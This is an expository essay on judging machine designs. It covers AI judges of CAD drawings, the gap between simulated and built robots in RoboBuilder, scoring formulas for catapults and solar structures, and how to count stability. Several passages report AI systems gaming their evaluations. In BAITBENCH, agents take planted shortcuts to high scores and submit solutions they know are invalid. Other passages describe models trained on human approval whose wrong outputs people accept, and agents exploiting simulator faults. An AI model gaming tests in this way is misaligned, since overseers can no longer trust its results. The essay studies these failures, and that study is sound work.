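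At the upper end, the judge disagrees with people exactly where they are wrong, which might happen if it measured clearances that people can't see. At the lower end, it exaggerates people's mistakes. The middle value of 0.40, the product of the two correlations, holds when the judge's disagreements with people are unrelated to performance. That may often be a sensible first guess, but it is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

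Two positive correlations in a chain, a and b, guarantee a positive correlation between the two ends only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If people's judgments correlate 0.5 with performance, the judge's scores must correlate more than 0.87 with people's judgments to guarantee a positive correlation with performance. All the correlations must come from the same set of designs, since they can change from one set to another.

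In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward used in training correlated 0.59 with human judgement, and human judgement correlated 0.49 with true correctness. These two figures alone are consistent with a correlation between the reward and correctness of anywhere from −0.41 to 0.99. But the reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests, and a correct program had to pass all of them, so every correct program earned the reward and the correlation could not be negative. It could still be low, because a program that passes two easy tests may fail many harder ones.

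### A judge of drawings

*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can design objects with several parts, such as chairs, tables and card holders. Each of the 106 tasks specifies the object's intended use, its parts and how they connect. Programs check whether the resulting CAD model is geometrically valid, has the right parts and joins them correctly. A model that can read images then judges from the engineering drawings whether the design has the structures it needs for its purpose, and whether its supports and connections look mechanically plausible.

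That last step assesses how plausible the designs look. Dong and colleagues describe its results as visual assessments, not physical validation, and note that nobody has manufactured or assembled even the reference designs.

To validate the judge, they compared it with four human raters on outputs for 20 of the design tasks. The best of three candidate judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a correlation of 0.72 with people on individual questions about a design and 0.84 on each design's overall score. Averaging would be expected to raise the correlation because it cancels random disagreements, but it doesn't cancel a shared misconception, as the bracket ratings showed. The sample is also small, and if the 0.84 is based on 20 pairs of scores, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.94.

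Dong and colleagues did not measure how well the human ratings predict performance. If the correlation between the two were 0.5, a judge that correlated 0.84 with people could correlate with performance anywhere from −0.05 to 0.89. The human ratings support the claim that the judge rates designs roughly as people do, but they don't show whether the chairs would hold a person up.

The programmed checks catch some faults that the visual judgement misses. Of GPT-6 Astra's 106 designs, 92 looked functional to the judge and 90 looked robust, so at least 76 looked both. Only 61 passed every check in the benchmark, so at least 15 designs satisfied the judge on both counts but failed a check on their geometry, parts or connections. These checks don't test performance either, but an overlapping part or a missing joint is a good reason to doubt that a design would work.

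The programmed checks also limit the harm a poor judge can do, since a design has to pass them as well as look right. The risk would grow if developers used the judge's ratings to train models or to pick the best of many designs, because both would select for whatever the judge overrates. Before doing so, they could simulate or build the 20 designs that people have already rated and compare the judge's ratings directly with performance, rather than relying on its agreement with people.

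## When the measured score is itself misleading

Comparing a judge's ratings with performance, as MUSE's developers could do, assumes that the performance figure is right. If it is, there is a simple argument for leaving judgement out of design altogether. People misjudge machines in predictable ways, so a designer should measure every candidate, build the one with the highest score and ignore its looks. The argument works only if three things are true:

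- The simulator predicts what the built machine will do.
- The test covers the whole job.
- The score ranks designs as the designer would rank them on reflection.

Testing built machines removes any doubt about the simulator, but the test can still leave out part of the job, and the score can still rank the results wrongly. Building is also slow. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of how built robots' behavior differs from simulators' predictions, recommends making the most of simulation because it keeps development affordable. RoboBuilder's obstacle-course robots show how much simulation can save. The AI agents that designed them ran 16,427 simulations, while people needed an estimated 240 hours to assemble, repair and test 135 physical robots.

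### Fifteen passes and no crossings

RoboBuilder is a good test of whether a simulator predicts reality, because Nehme and colleagues built every design that passed the basic task in simulation. The task is to cross an obstacle, such as a ramp, a gap, a wall, a seesaw or a rope. To pass, a robot has to reach the goal within a time limit and stay upright there for five seconds. It has to do this from the normal start, from one shifted by a millimetre and from one delayed by a twentieth of a second.

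The researchers set up their first simulator in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics. They took the friction, joint strengths and motor behaviour from public data about the parts, and estimated the rest. Fifteen robots passed in simulation. They built all 15 and tried them 44 times on the real courses, but none crossed.

Fifteen failures in a row could be partly bad luck. If each passing design had a chance p of crossing for real, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no crossings would be (1 − p)¹⁵. This drops to 5 per cent when

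p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18,

so the true rate would be below about 18 per cent, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence.

But the designs were not independent, because they used the same stock of parts and had passed in a simulator with the same errors. Tyres gripped the boards less than in the simulator, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes. If one wrong value for grip caused five failures, those five provide little more evidence about the simulator than one would. If the 15 failures carried only as much information as three independent ones, the upper limit would be 63 per cent. Treating the 44 tries as separate trials would be even more misleading, because it would count each faulty robot several times and lower the limit to about 7 per cent.

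Shared errors do more harm when someone is searching for designs that pass. A simulator that models too much grip will pass robots that depend on grip, and an agent that keeps revising until a design passes is likely to end up with one of those robots.

### Correcting the simulator

Nehme and colleagues assigned Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to correct the simulator. The agent first asked people to take simple measurements with the actual parts. For example, they tilted a course board until a plain brick began to slide. A brick slides when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, so sliding at 23 degrees meant a coefficient of 0.42. They also hung beams from a joint held by a friction pin. The pin withstood a torque of about 4.5 newton-millimetres, but the simulator had assumed 24.5, which made every such joint more than five times as strong as the real one.

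The agent then compared videos of the real runs with simulations of the same runs at matching moments. Some differences disappeared when it adjusted a number. Removing others required physical effects that the simulator lacked.

| What happened on the real course | What the agent added to the simulator |
|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Studded joints that release under overload or impact |
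| The battery and the parts under it peeled off on the steps | Joints that come apart gradually |
| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely mounted bevel gears that slip |
| Cars tipped onto their free middle wheels over the gap | Friction in free axles under load |

The agent kept a change to the simulator only if it reproduced the outcomes of the runs used for fitting and also held up on separate validation runs. The corrected simulator predicted 35 of 38 runs, including nine of the ten validation runs. These figures somewhat overstate the simulator's accuracy, because the validation runs helped decide which changes to keep. A fairer test needed robots built after the agent made its corrections.

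### Two passes in three

RoboBuilder's four agents then designed their robots with the corrected simulator. Across the three difficulty levels, 86 designs passed, and 57 of them (66 per cent) crossed the real course.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |

This is a large improvement on none of 15, although the two figures come from different designs. Simulated crossing times also predicted real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 among 48 robots that crossed both in simulation and in reality.

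The drop at level 3 does not have to mean that the simulator models hard courses less accurately. Suppose that it passes 90 per cent of the designs that would really work and 10 per cent of those that would not. If 30 per cent of the designs an agent tries would work, the share of passes that hold is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

If only 8 per cent of designs would work, a design that passes the same simulator has a 0.44 probability of working. A hard task has many more bad designs that could pass by mistake, so a pass deserves less trust even if the simulator is equally accurate on every task.

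The real test was in one respect easier than the simulated one, because a design counted as crossing if it reached the goal in any of up to three tries. At levels 1 and 2, 68 per cent of individual tries succeeded. If the tries had been independent, about 97 per cent of robots would have crossed at least once in three (1 − 0.32³ ≈ 0.97), but only 73 per cent did. So a robot that failed once was likely to fail again, which suggests faults in the design or in that particular build more than bad luck. Nehme and colleagues built each design only once, so their results can't separate design faults from build faults.

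A simulator can also reject machines that work. Nehme and colleagues did not build designs that failed in simulation, except for four robots, one from each agent, that were each designed to cross all ten level-1 obstacles. People ran these robots on every course, whatever the simulator had predicted. The predicted and real totals were both 19 crossings out of 40, but two robots crossed one more obstacle than predicted and the other two crossed one fewer, so at least four individual predictions were wrong. Opus 5.5's robot failed the row of bumps in the official simulation but passed in seven of ten repeats with slightly different starts, timing and battery strength.

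The 66 per cent figure also applies only to designs that agents had revised until they passed. In separate tasks, the agents then made their robots as light or as fast as possible. Depending on the agent, the median lightened robot had 52 to 70 per cent of its original mass, and the median faster robot took 22 to 58 per cent of its original time. These changes may remove whatever margin protected the first design from the simulator's errors. Nehme and colleagues physically tested only one of these robots, a lightened one, and it failed.

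### Redesigning after a real failure

At levels 1 and 2, 18 of the 67 designs that passed in simulation failed to cross in reality. Nehme and colleagues sent each failure back to the agent that designed the robot, with videos of the real attempts. The agent had to write down where the real run differed from the simulated one and whether the cause was the design, the simulator or the build. It could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the correction made the failed robot fail in simulation too. One agent noticed that a grooved wheel rolling along a cord touches it at the bottom of the groove. The simulator used the wheel's outer radius, so it overestimated how far the robot moved with each turn.

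Before being built, each redesign had to pass the ordinary test and at least three of five further simulations that varied motor strength, timing and uncertain physical values. For 13 of the 18 failed designs, the redesigned robot crossed. Four redesigns still failed, and one agent found no redesign that passed these tests. The redesigns raised the share of designs that crossed at levels 1 and 2 from 73 to 93 per cent.

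It is tempting to credit the whole rise to the videos, but a second attempt would have helped anyway. If each failed task had simply received a fresh design with the usual 73 per cent chance of crossing, the expected share after two attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.93,

the same as the observed figure. The comparison is probably unfair to the videos, since the tasks that defeated the first robot were presumably harder than average and a blind second attempt would have done worse on them. There is also some sign that the agents used what they saw. When a robot had failed partway across, they usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven of those replacements crossed. To measure what the videos contributed, researchers could give a second group of agents only the news that their robot had failed. The redesigned robots also faced the same obstacle that had defeated their predecessors,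 so the 93 per cent shows recovery from known failures and does not predict how the next new design will do.

### Scoring without doing the job

Even in a simulator with perfect physics, a machine that doesn't do its job can pass if the rule for success leaves something out. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap and lists it as one part of the reality gap between simulators and built machines, along with errors in the simulated physics and sensors, and situations that training did not cover. In its example, a robot inserts a part into a fixture, and the rule may count a success when the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not stay there. The paper recommends comparing the rule's results with physical outcomes and then redefining success. The partial tests that FunCADBench's agents wrote for their own machines had the same weakness.

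An omission of this kind may do no harm while people design the machines, because they know what the machine is for. It matters more when a program searches for high scores. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who evolve designs on computers for stories about surprising results. They received 90 and published 32. One group of stories concerns scoring rules, known in this field as fitness functions, that rewarded the wrong thing.

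Peter Krcah wanted to evolve virtual creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower can't raise. Scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They got the foot of the pole off the ground and scored well without jumping, by toppling head first so that the foot swung high into the air.

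Other stories concern errors in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a ship, scoring them higher for putting less force on the aircraft. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces that would have destroyed a real aircraft, but the forces were so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero.

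Karl Sims's virtual swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Sims's simulator moved forward in short time steps with Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. For a part that oscillates like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + ω²Δt²,

where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt the length of the step. Slow movements gain almost nothing. At ωΔt = 0.1, though, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and doubles in about 70 steps. The error was harmless for the motions Sims had in mind, and evolution favoured the motions for which it was large. In another of the stories, creatures with only a few cells caused the simulator to take longer steps, which made its errors larger.

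Exploits like these still turn up. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write and revise programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions, so that some of them face the sun at any hour. A simulator scored each structure by the energy it collected in a day. The first search found structures about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, where light could pass underneath. A coding agent identified the problem and proposed a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. The structure loses most of its score if the check misses even one panel.

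The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator works out shadows by tracing rays of light and checking whether a surface blocks them, but it missed surfaces this close together, so light passed through solid panels and several panels could collect the same sunlight. Once the researchers closed both loopholes, the best structure collected 2.9 per cent more energy than an earlier human-designed open cube with the same panel area.

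Each repair removes only an exploit that someone has found. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which researchers fixed one fault in the simulated world and the agents went on to find others. Eventually the seekers rode on top of boxes to get past the hiders' forts. A team that alternates between searching and repairing has to decide when the winning designs look legitimate enough to stop, and it can't use the score to decide because the score is what it is checking.

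AI agents can exploit loopholes in a test even though, unlike evolution, they can read instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks in which the researchers had planted shortcuts to a high score. The agents took a shortcut in 57.1 per cent of runs, and they often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. Adding instructions about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, which suggests that explaining the purpose of a test is a weak substitute for closing its loopholes. Because of this setup, and because the tasks used artificial tables of data rather than machines, the 57.1 per cent figure does not show how often an ordinary engineering test would go wrong.

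### A structure fitted to one day

A test can also misrepresent a job without containing any error. Brenner and colleagues scored their solar structures in Boston on a single day chosen for illustration, 21 June, and counted only direct sunlight. When allowed a large panel area, the search settled on a waffle-like structure whose east–west partitions lean 19 degrees to the south. That lean matches the noon sun in Boston on 21 June, which is 19 degrees from vertical. At noon on the winter solstice the sun is about 66 degrees from vertical, so the partitions are misaligned by about 47 degrees.

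The waffle is physically possible and would collect the predicted energy on a clear day in June, but a homeowner would want to know how it performs over the whole year. Repeating the simulation on twelve days spread across it would probably produce a different shape. A test has to leave some things out to be practical, so the designer should check whether a winning feature owes its advantage to something the test held fixed.

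### Height times distance

Even if a test records everything that matters, someone has to turn the records into a single number. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, trained a language model to build catapults in BesiegeField, the simulated world of standard blocks. They scored each valid catapult by

(maximum height of the boulder) × (maximum distance of the boulder).

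A throw that rises 20 metres and lands 20 metres away scores 400. A throw that rises 5 metres and lands 60 metres away scores 300, although it goes three times as far. The lower-scoring catapult is also more powerful, since on level ground without air resistance its boulder would need about 2.35 times as much kinetic energy at launch.

For a boulder that leaves at speed v and angle θ, the height is v² sin²θ / (2g) and the distance is v² sin(2θ) / g, so the score is

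v⁴ sin³θ cos θ / g².

The score is largest at a launch angle of 60 degrees, whereas the distance is largest at 45. A catapult tuned for the score throws 13 per cent less far than the same machine tuned for distance, but scores 30 per cent more. The score also rises with the fourth power of launch speed, which exaggerates differences between machines. A boulder that leaves 10 per cent faster at the same angle goes 21 per cent farther but scores 46 per cent more.

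Whether the formula is wrong depends on what the catapult is for. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as throwing boulders over long distances, and by that description the ranking of the two throws is backwards. But their instructions to the model also ask for height and speed, and height would matter for clearing a castle wall. The formula reflects a choice of purpose that can't be determined from the simulator or the model.

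Height is also in the formula because a score based on distance alone would favour machines that roll the boulder along the ground or drive off with it. Multiplying by height brings the score for rolling close to zero, but a vehicle that held the boulder 2 metres up and drove 200 metres would still score 400, as much as the high throw. Zhang and colleagues therefore surrounded the building area with a wall of medium height, so that a vehicle can't simply drive out and a boulder can't roll out. They also gave a score of zero to any machine whose boulder never rises above 3 metres.

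Under the 3-metre rule, a 45-degree throw from ground level would score nothing unless it went farther than 12 metres, because it rises to only a quarter of its distance. Catapults release their boulders from some way up, which makes the rule less severe, but a model that is just beginning to learn will still get the same zero for a near miss as for a machine that does nothing. The formula also multiplies the greatest height by the greatest distance, even if the boulder reaches them at different times, so a boulder that went almost straight up, dropped just beyond the wall and rolled on would get credit for the roll. If distance is the aim, it would be simpler to keep the wall and measure where the boulder first lands.

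Scoring the same results with another reasonable formula can show whether the choice of formula matters. The two example throws swap ranks when they are scored by distance instead of the product. Nehme and colleagues ran this kind of check on RoboBuilder's overall score, which averages four measures of an agent's success. The four agents kept the same order under a geometric mean and under average ranks. However, ten obstacles were too few to determine the order of the agents below first place.

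### What watching a run adds

In Krcah's experiment the numbers looked like a breakthrough, but watching the creatures showed at once that they were not jumping. A floating solar panel is just as obvious in a picture. Recognising whether a machine has done its job is often easier than predicting whether it will, because the simulator has already worked out how the forces combine. A viewer who knows what jumping is can also reject a toppling pole that nobody thought to forbid in advance, and formulas are weakest in such cases.

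Watching is much less useful for finding errors in the simulator's physics. In a simulation with too much friction, a robot that climbs a ramp looks just like a robot with good tyres. People could see the tyres slip and the joints pull apart only in videos of the real runs. Faults can also be too small to see, like the slivers of solar panel, or out of view, as when the robotic hand in OpenAI's experiment only appeared to hold an object. Some of the exploits in *BAITBENCH* show up only in the record of what the agent did, so a reviewer who inspected just the finished product would miss them.

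It is hard to establish how reliably people notice such exploits. Lehman and colleagues could collect only stories in which somebody had noticed one. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened, so the stories may make detection look easier than it was. The closest measurement comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that people accepted between 48 and 70 per cent of a model's wrong outputs after it had been trained on human approval. Those outputs were answers and programs, and people may detect exploits more reliably when watching a catapult. An experiment could settle this by showing people a mix of legitimate simulated runs and runs with known exploits, then counting both the exploits they catch and the legitimate runs they reject.

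A viewer would not have to be very good to be useful. Take RoboBuilder's rate, at which 66 per cent of passes hold, and suppose that someone watching could reject half of the bad designs at the price of rejecting a tenth of the good ones. The share of good designs among the rest would be

(0.66 × 0.9) / (0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78.

A robot's appearance may also hold information that the simulator missed. Among the 86 robots that passed in simulation, those that crossed for real tended to have fewer pieces. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful robot and one failed one, the successful robot would have fewer pieces about two times in three, so a person who distrusted the more complicated robot would usually have been right. Fewer pieces mean fewer joints to come loose and fewer mistakes in assembly. Part of this pattern may come from the harder levels, which could require larger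 robots and also produced more failures. Comparing robots built for the same obstacle at the same level would show how much of the pattern remains.

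## Including stability in the objective

A catapult scored only on distance gets no credit for still working after someone bumps it or loads a slightly heavier boulder. Zhang and colleagues write that design systems will need aims besides the task score, including robustness, safety, fabrication cost and ease of modification. To add one of these to an objective, the rule that turns a design's results into a score, a designer has to decide how to measure it and how much distance to give up for it. Both decisions are hard for stability because the word covers several properties and a machine can be too stable.

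### Stability at rest, stability in motion and robustness

A machine is stable at rest if it stays upright on a slope or after a small push. It is stable in motion if it returns to its intended course or position after a disturbance, as some aeroplanes level themselves after a gust. Robustness is broader than stability and means how well performance holds up under varied conditions. A catapult that is almost impossible to tip over may still not be robust, for example if it throws 30 metres short when the boulder is a little too heavy.

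Stability at rest is the easiest to calculate. Imagine tilting a machine about one bottom edge. Let b be half the width of its base and h the height of its centre of mass, the point where its weight in effect acts, and suppose that this point lies above the middle of the base. A line from the edge to the centre of mass leans inwards at first, by an angle whose tangent is b/h. As the machine tilts, the line turns with it. Once the line is vertical, the weight acts directly above the edge, and any further tilt brings the machine down. The tipping angle is therefore

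α = arctan(b/h).

*Perceived Object Stability Depends on Multisensory Estimates of Gravity* calls this the critical angle. With b = 0.5 metres and h = 1 metre, it is 26.6 degrees, and doubling the height to 2 metres reduces it to 14.0 degrees. The machine's mass does not affect the angle, but it does affect how hard someone has to push to tip the machine over. The centre of mass has to rise by √(b² + h²) − h, about 12 centimetres for the lower machine and 6 for the taller one, and lifting a heavier machine that far takes more energy.

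People judge tipping reasonably well. In *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) asked adults and young children whether objects tilted at the edge of a table would fall to the ground or back onto the table. The adults seemed to rely on the object's geometric centre. When two objects had the same height but different centres, so that their tipping angles differed by 8.5 degrees, the adults' estimates differed by 3.8 degrees. When the objects had the same centre but different heights, the estimates did not differ reliably. Both adults and children expected objects to fall to the ground at smaller tilts than they really would.

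A machine's centre of mass matches its geometric centre only if its mass is evenly spread, which is seldom true. If a wooden catapult has its geometric centre at 1 metre but an iron counterweight raises its centre of mass to 1.4 metres, it tips at 19.7 degrees instead of 26.6. An observer can therefore judge stability at rest fairly well if the heavy parts are visible and recognisably heavy.

People can see only part of a machine's robustness. The block-tower experiments suggested that people notice when a small shift would topple a stack, but a picture does not show how performance depends on grip, motor strength or timing. Stability in motion is harder still to see, even in a familiar machine like a bicycle.

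### A bicycle that balances itself

Many bicycles stay upright without a rider if someone gives them a push, because they steer into each lean, which brings the wheels back under the frame. The usual explanation is a combination of the gyroscopic effect and trail. The gyroscopic effect turns a spinning front wheel towards the side it leans to. Trail is the distance by which the front wheel touches the ground behind the line of the steering axis, typically 2 to 10 centimetres on modern bicycles. It makes the wheel follow like a caster on a shopping trolley.

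Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, tested whether a bicycle needs either. They started from a standard mathematical model that describes a bicycle with 25 numbers for its geometry and masses. After a small disturbance, the lean and steering angles in this model change as a sum of terms of the form

e^(λt),

where t is time and the four values of λ depend on the bicycle and its speed. The bicycle is self-stable if the real part of every λ is negative, because every term then dies away. A real part of −1 per second halves a disturbance in about 0.7 seconds, while +1 doubles it in the same time. A single positive value is enough to make the bicycle fall.

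The researchers used the model to find a self-stable design without the usual features, and built it. It had small wheels, extra disks that spun backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and a front wheel that touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. The model predicted that it would balance itself above 2.3 metres per second. When they pushed it and let go, it stayed upright until it slowed to about 2 metres per second. When they hit the frame sideways at a higher speed, it wobbled and recovered.

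Kooijman and colleagues attribute the self-steering to the position of the front assembly's mass, which is ahead of the steering axis and lower than the mass of the frame. A low mass topples faster than a high one, just as a pencil balanced on its end falls faster than a broomstick. The front therefore starts to fall first and turns the steering into the fall. But they found that turning into a fall is not enough for stability, and they have no simple physical explanation of why this bicycle steers by the right amount at the right moment.

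Gyroscopic effects and trail still often help a bicycle stay stable, and an ordinary bicycle in the model lost its self-stability when the researchers set the gyroscopic terms to zero. But they also found designs with gyroscopic wheels and normal trail that are unstable at every speed. A bad adjustment to just the trail, the gyroscopic effect or the front mass can make almost any self-stable bicycle unstable. An observer can therefore learn little about a bicycle's stability from its trail alone. The researchers did find that every self-stable bicycle in their model needs a leftward twist on the handlebars to hold a steady right turn, a simple property that a rider could feel but that does not show in a picture.

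### How stable an aeroplane should be

Even a perfect measure of stability does not settle how much stability a machine should have. Aircraft designers disagreed about this for decades. Walter Vincenti, an emeritus professor of aeronautical engineering at Stanford, told the history in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* (Invention & Technology, 1988). An inherently stable aeroplane returns to steady flight after a gust even if the pilot lets go of the controls.

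The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the two camps chauffeurs and airmen. The chauffeurs, mostly Europeans, wanted an aeroplane that needed only steering, like a car. They had experimented mainly with pilotless models, which cannot fly without inherent stability, and they assumed that a piloted aeroplane needed just as much. The airmen, who included Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers, cared more about control. They saw that stability and control conflict, because the more strongly an aeroplane returns to its course, the harder it is for a pilot to change that course.

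The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane was unstable in pitch and from side to side. The sideways instability was apparently mostly deliberate, while the pitch instability was probably an accident. According to Abzug and Larrabee's *Early Developments in Stability and Control*, the aeroplane was so unstable that hardly anyone else could have flown it. The Wrights had trained on a glider the year before.

By 1916, researchers in Britain and the United States could use wind tunnels to measure how stable a design was, but not to decide how stable it should be. Researchers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported the general view that an aeroplane should be "stable, but not too stable." Many pilots wanted less stability than that. French pilots had once asked for aeroplanes with no stability in pitch, because the stable ones moved too violently in gusty air. Several successful aircraft of the First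 World War were unstable, including the Sopwith Camel and the Curtiss "Jenny", on which thousands learned to fly. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen wrote that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one if the controls were light.

Instability was still dangerous. Abzug and Larrabee report that the Camel killed many student pilots. Its main fuel tank was behind the pilot, so a fully loaded aircraft was tail-heavy and unstable in pitch just after take-off, and the pilot had to concentrate constantly to keep it from stalling. The tail was also too small, so any stall became a spin, and instability in pitch was therefore not the only cause of the deaths.

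Engineers came to agree on the need for stability between 1920 and 1935. Vincenti attributes this mainly to changes in the pilot's job. Longer flights made constant correction exhausting, and faster landings made it dangerous. Pilots also began to fly in cloud by their instruments, and had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. In 1935 the designer Kelly Johnson called the reasons for stability "more or less obvious." Nobody recorded a decision, so Vincenti has to infer the causes from what engineers wrote. Better knowledge probably contributed too. Some of the early designers may have built unstable aircraft because they didn't know how to build stable ones, and by the end of the 1920s a textbook argued that there was no longer any excuse for instability.

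Human intuition and measured performance later diverged again. Designers now make some fighter jets unstable on purpose so that they respond faster, and automatic controls keep them steady for the pilot.

The best amount of stability thus changed with the pilot's task and the available technology, while the physics stayed the same. An objective that rewards every increase in stability would have been wrong throughout. A designer can instead set a range for stability, as Berger and colleagues did when they required a safety factor between 2 and 5. The designer can also score performance on the task, such as how closely a pilot can hold a course for three hours in rough air, so that stability counts only as far as it improves that performance.

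### Three ways to count it

Suppose a designer is choosing among three catapults and has tested each one undisturbed and in a series of runs disturbed by a nudge to the frame, uneven ground or a slightly heavier boulder. For simplicity, assume that each disturbed run either reaches the full distance or fails and throws nothing. The success rate in the disturbed runs then measures robustness, including recovery from the nudges. The designer could add this rate to the score as a weighted term, set a minimum for it, or average the distance over the disturbed runs.

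| Catapult | Distance | Success in disturbed runs | Distance/100 + 0.3 × success rate | Success of at least 75%? | Average distance, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m | 40% | **1.12** | No | 40 m |
| B | 80 m | 80% | 1.04 | **Yes, and throws farthest** | 64 m |
| C | 70 m | 95% | 0.985 | Yes | **66.5 m** |

Each method picks a different machine from the same test results.

A, which fails in most disturbed runs, has the highest weighted sum. A weight of 0.3 means one percentage point of reliability is worth 0.3 metres of distance, so A's 20-metre lead over B outweighs its 40-point deficit in reliability. B scores highest once the weight passes 0.5, and C once it passes about 0.67. Few people could say in advance whether the right weight is 0.3 or 0.7. An easier question is how many metres they would give up for ten more successful runs in a hundred. An answer of 3 metres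 gives a weight of 0.3, and 7 metres gives 0.7.

A minimum requirement is often easier to state, and it prevents extra distance from making up for reliability below the minimum. RoboBuilder, for example, required its robots to pass from a normal, a shifted and a delayed start. But a minimum gives no credit for exceeding it, so C's extra 15 points don't count. The result also depends more on luck when the designer runs few tests. In 20 disturbed runs, a machine with a true success rate of 80 per cent would miss the 75 per cent minimum about one time in five, and a machine with a true rate of 70 per cent would meet it about two times in five. With 100 runs, the chances of these errors fall to about 9 and 16 per cent.

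A minimum also gives an automatic search no guidance if every early design misses it. Requiring boulders to rise above 3 metres had this drawback. A designer can start with a low minimum and raise it as the designs improve.

The average picks C. For a design d tested under K disturbances δₖ, it is

(1/K) Σ distance(d, δₖ), summed over runs k = 1 to K.

Nobody has to choose a weight, but the choice of disturbances does the same work. Suppose that the catapult meets a disturbance in only a share q of its real uses and always succeeds in the rest. With D for the undisturbed distance and s for the success rate in disturbed runs, the expected distance is

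D × (1 − q + qs).

A is then best if q is below about 45 per cent, B is best between 45 and 80 per cent, and C is best above 80 per cent. Testing only disturbed runs amounts to assuming that q is 100 per cent. If average distance is what matters, a designer who expects a disturbance in one use out of four should therefore build A.

Counting a failure as zero treats it as a wasted throw, which may not be appropriate. If a failed throw wrecks the catapult, it should count as a large loss, which favours C even when disturbances are rare. In a contest that counts only the longest of ten throws, failures hardly matter, and A would have a 99 per cent chance of reaching 100 metres at least once even if every throw were disturbed. The antenna designers at NASA used a stricter rule and kept the worst result of several. That rule would not distinguish the three catapults here, since each fails at least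 once and would get zero.

### Brick structures that have to stand

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) used stability as a minimum requirement in a system for designing toy-brick structures. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, they trained a small language model, BrickGPT, to turn descriptions of objects such as chairs or guitars into lists of bricks and positions. They trained it on more than 47,000 structures, all stable, but it still often designed ones that would collapse.

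To detect these, a program looks for a set of forces that would hold every brick still, with as little strain on the connections as possible. Bricks grip each other by friction, and the researchers took 0.98 newtons as the most that a connection can supply. If Dᵢ is the largest friction force that brick i needs, its score is

sᵢ = (0.98 − Dᵢ) / 0.98.

A brick that needs half the available friction scores 0.5. The score is zero if the brick needs more than is available, or if no set of forces can balance it. A structure counts as stable only if every brick scores above zero.

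BrickGPT places one brick at a time. If a brick is not in the library, lies outside the grid or collides with another, the system rejects it and the model tries again. The system checks stability only after the model has finished, because many structures that are stable when complete are unstable when half built. If the result is unstable, the system deletes the first unstable brick and every brick placed after it, and the model continues from there. Pun and colleagues call this a rollback. They allowed up to 100 rollbacks per structure and tested the system on 250 descriptions.

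| Version | No misplaced or colliding bricks | Stable | Mean brick score | Lowest brick score, averaged over structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.956 | 0.325 |
| Each brick checked, no rollback | 100% | 24.0% | 0.947 | 0.228 |
| Each brick checked, with rollback | 100% | 98.8% | 0.996 | 0.915 |

Rollback raised the share of stable structures from 24.0 to 98.8 per cent, and the structures matched their descriptions as well as before. The median structure needed two rollbacks and took 41 seconds. The requirement has to apply to the weakest brick because a structure can collapse even when its mean brick score is high. In the table, the mean score without rollback was 0.947, yet three quarters of the structures would have collapsed. If 95 of 100 bricks score 1 and the other five score 0, the mean is 0.95 and the structure fails.

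The system enforces a form of stability at rest. The structures sit on a fixed baseplate, so they cannot tip over as a whole, and the calculation does not model nudges. A brick that scores 0.01 passes, although the structure might not hold if its bricks fit together slightly more loosely. To get more robust structures, a designer could raise the minimum score above zero or repeat the calculation with less friction.

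Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, instead trained a model with a weighted sum as its reward. The reward gives up to 5 points for filling the requested shape, up to 3 for bricks that bridge the gaps between those below, and up to 2 for forming a single connected piece, and it subtracts up to 10 for collisions. The trained model needs no checks while it builds. Its structures had no collisions in 99 per cent of cases, and they got the highest possible stability scores. It took 58 seconds per structure, compared with 895 for BrickGPT with rollback on the same test. The comparison puts BrickGPT at a disadvantage because it learned to work from descriptions, and the test specified each shape as a set of points.

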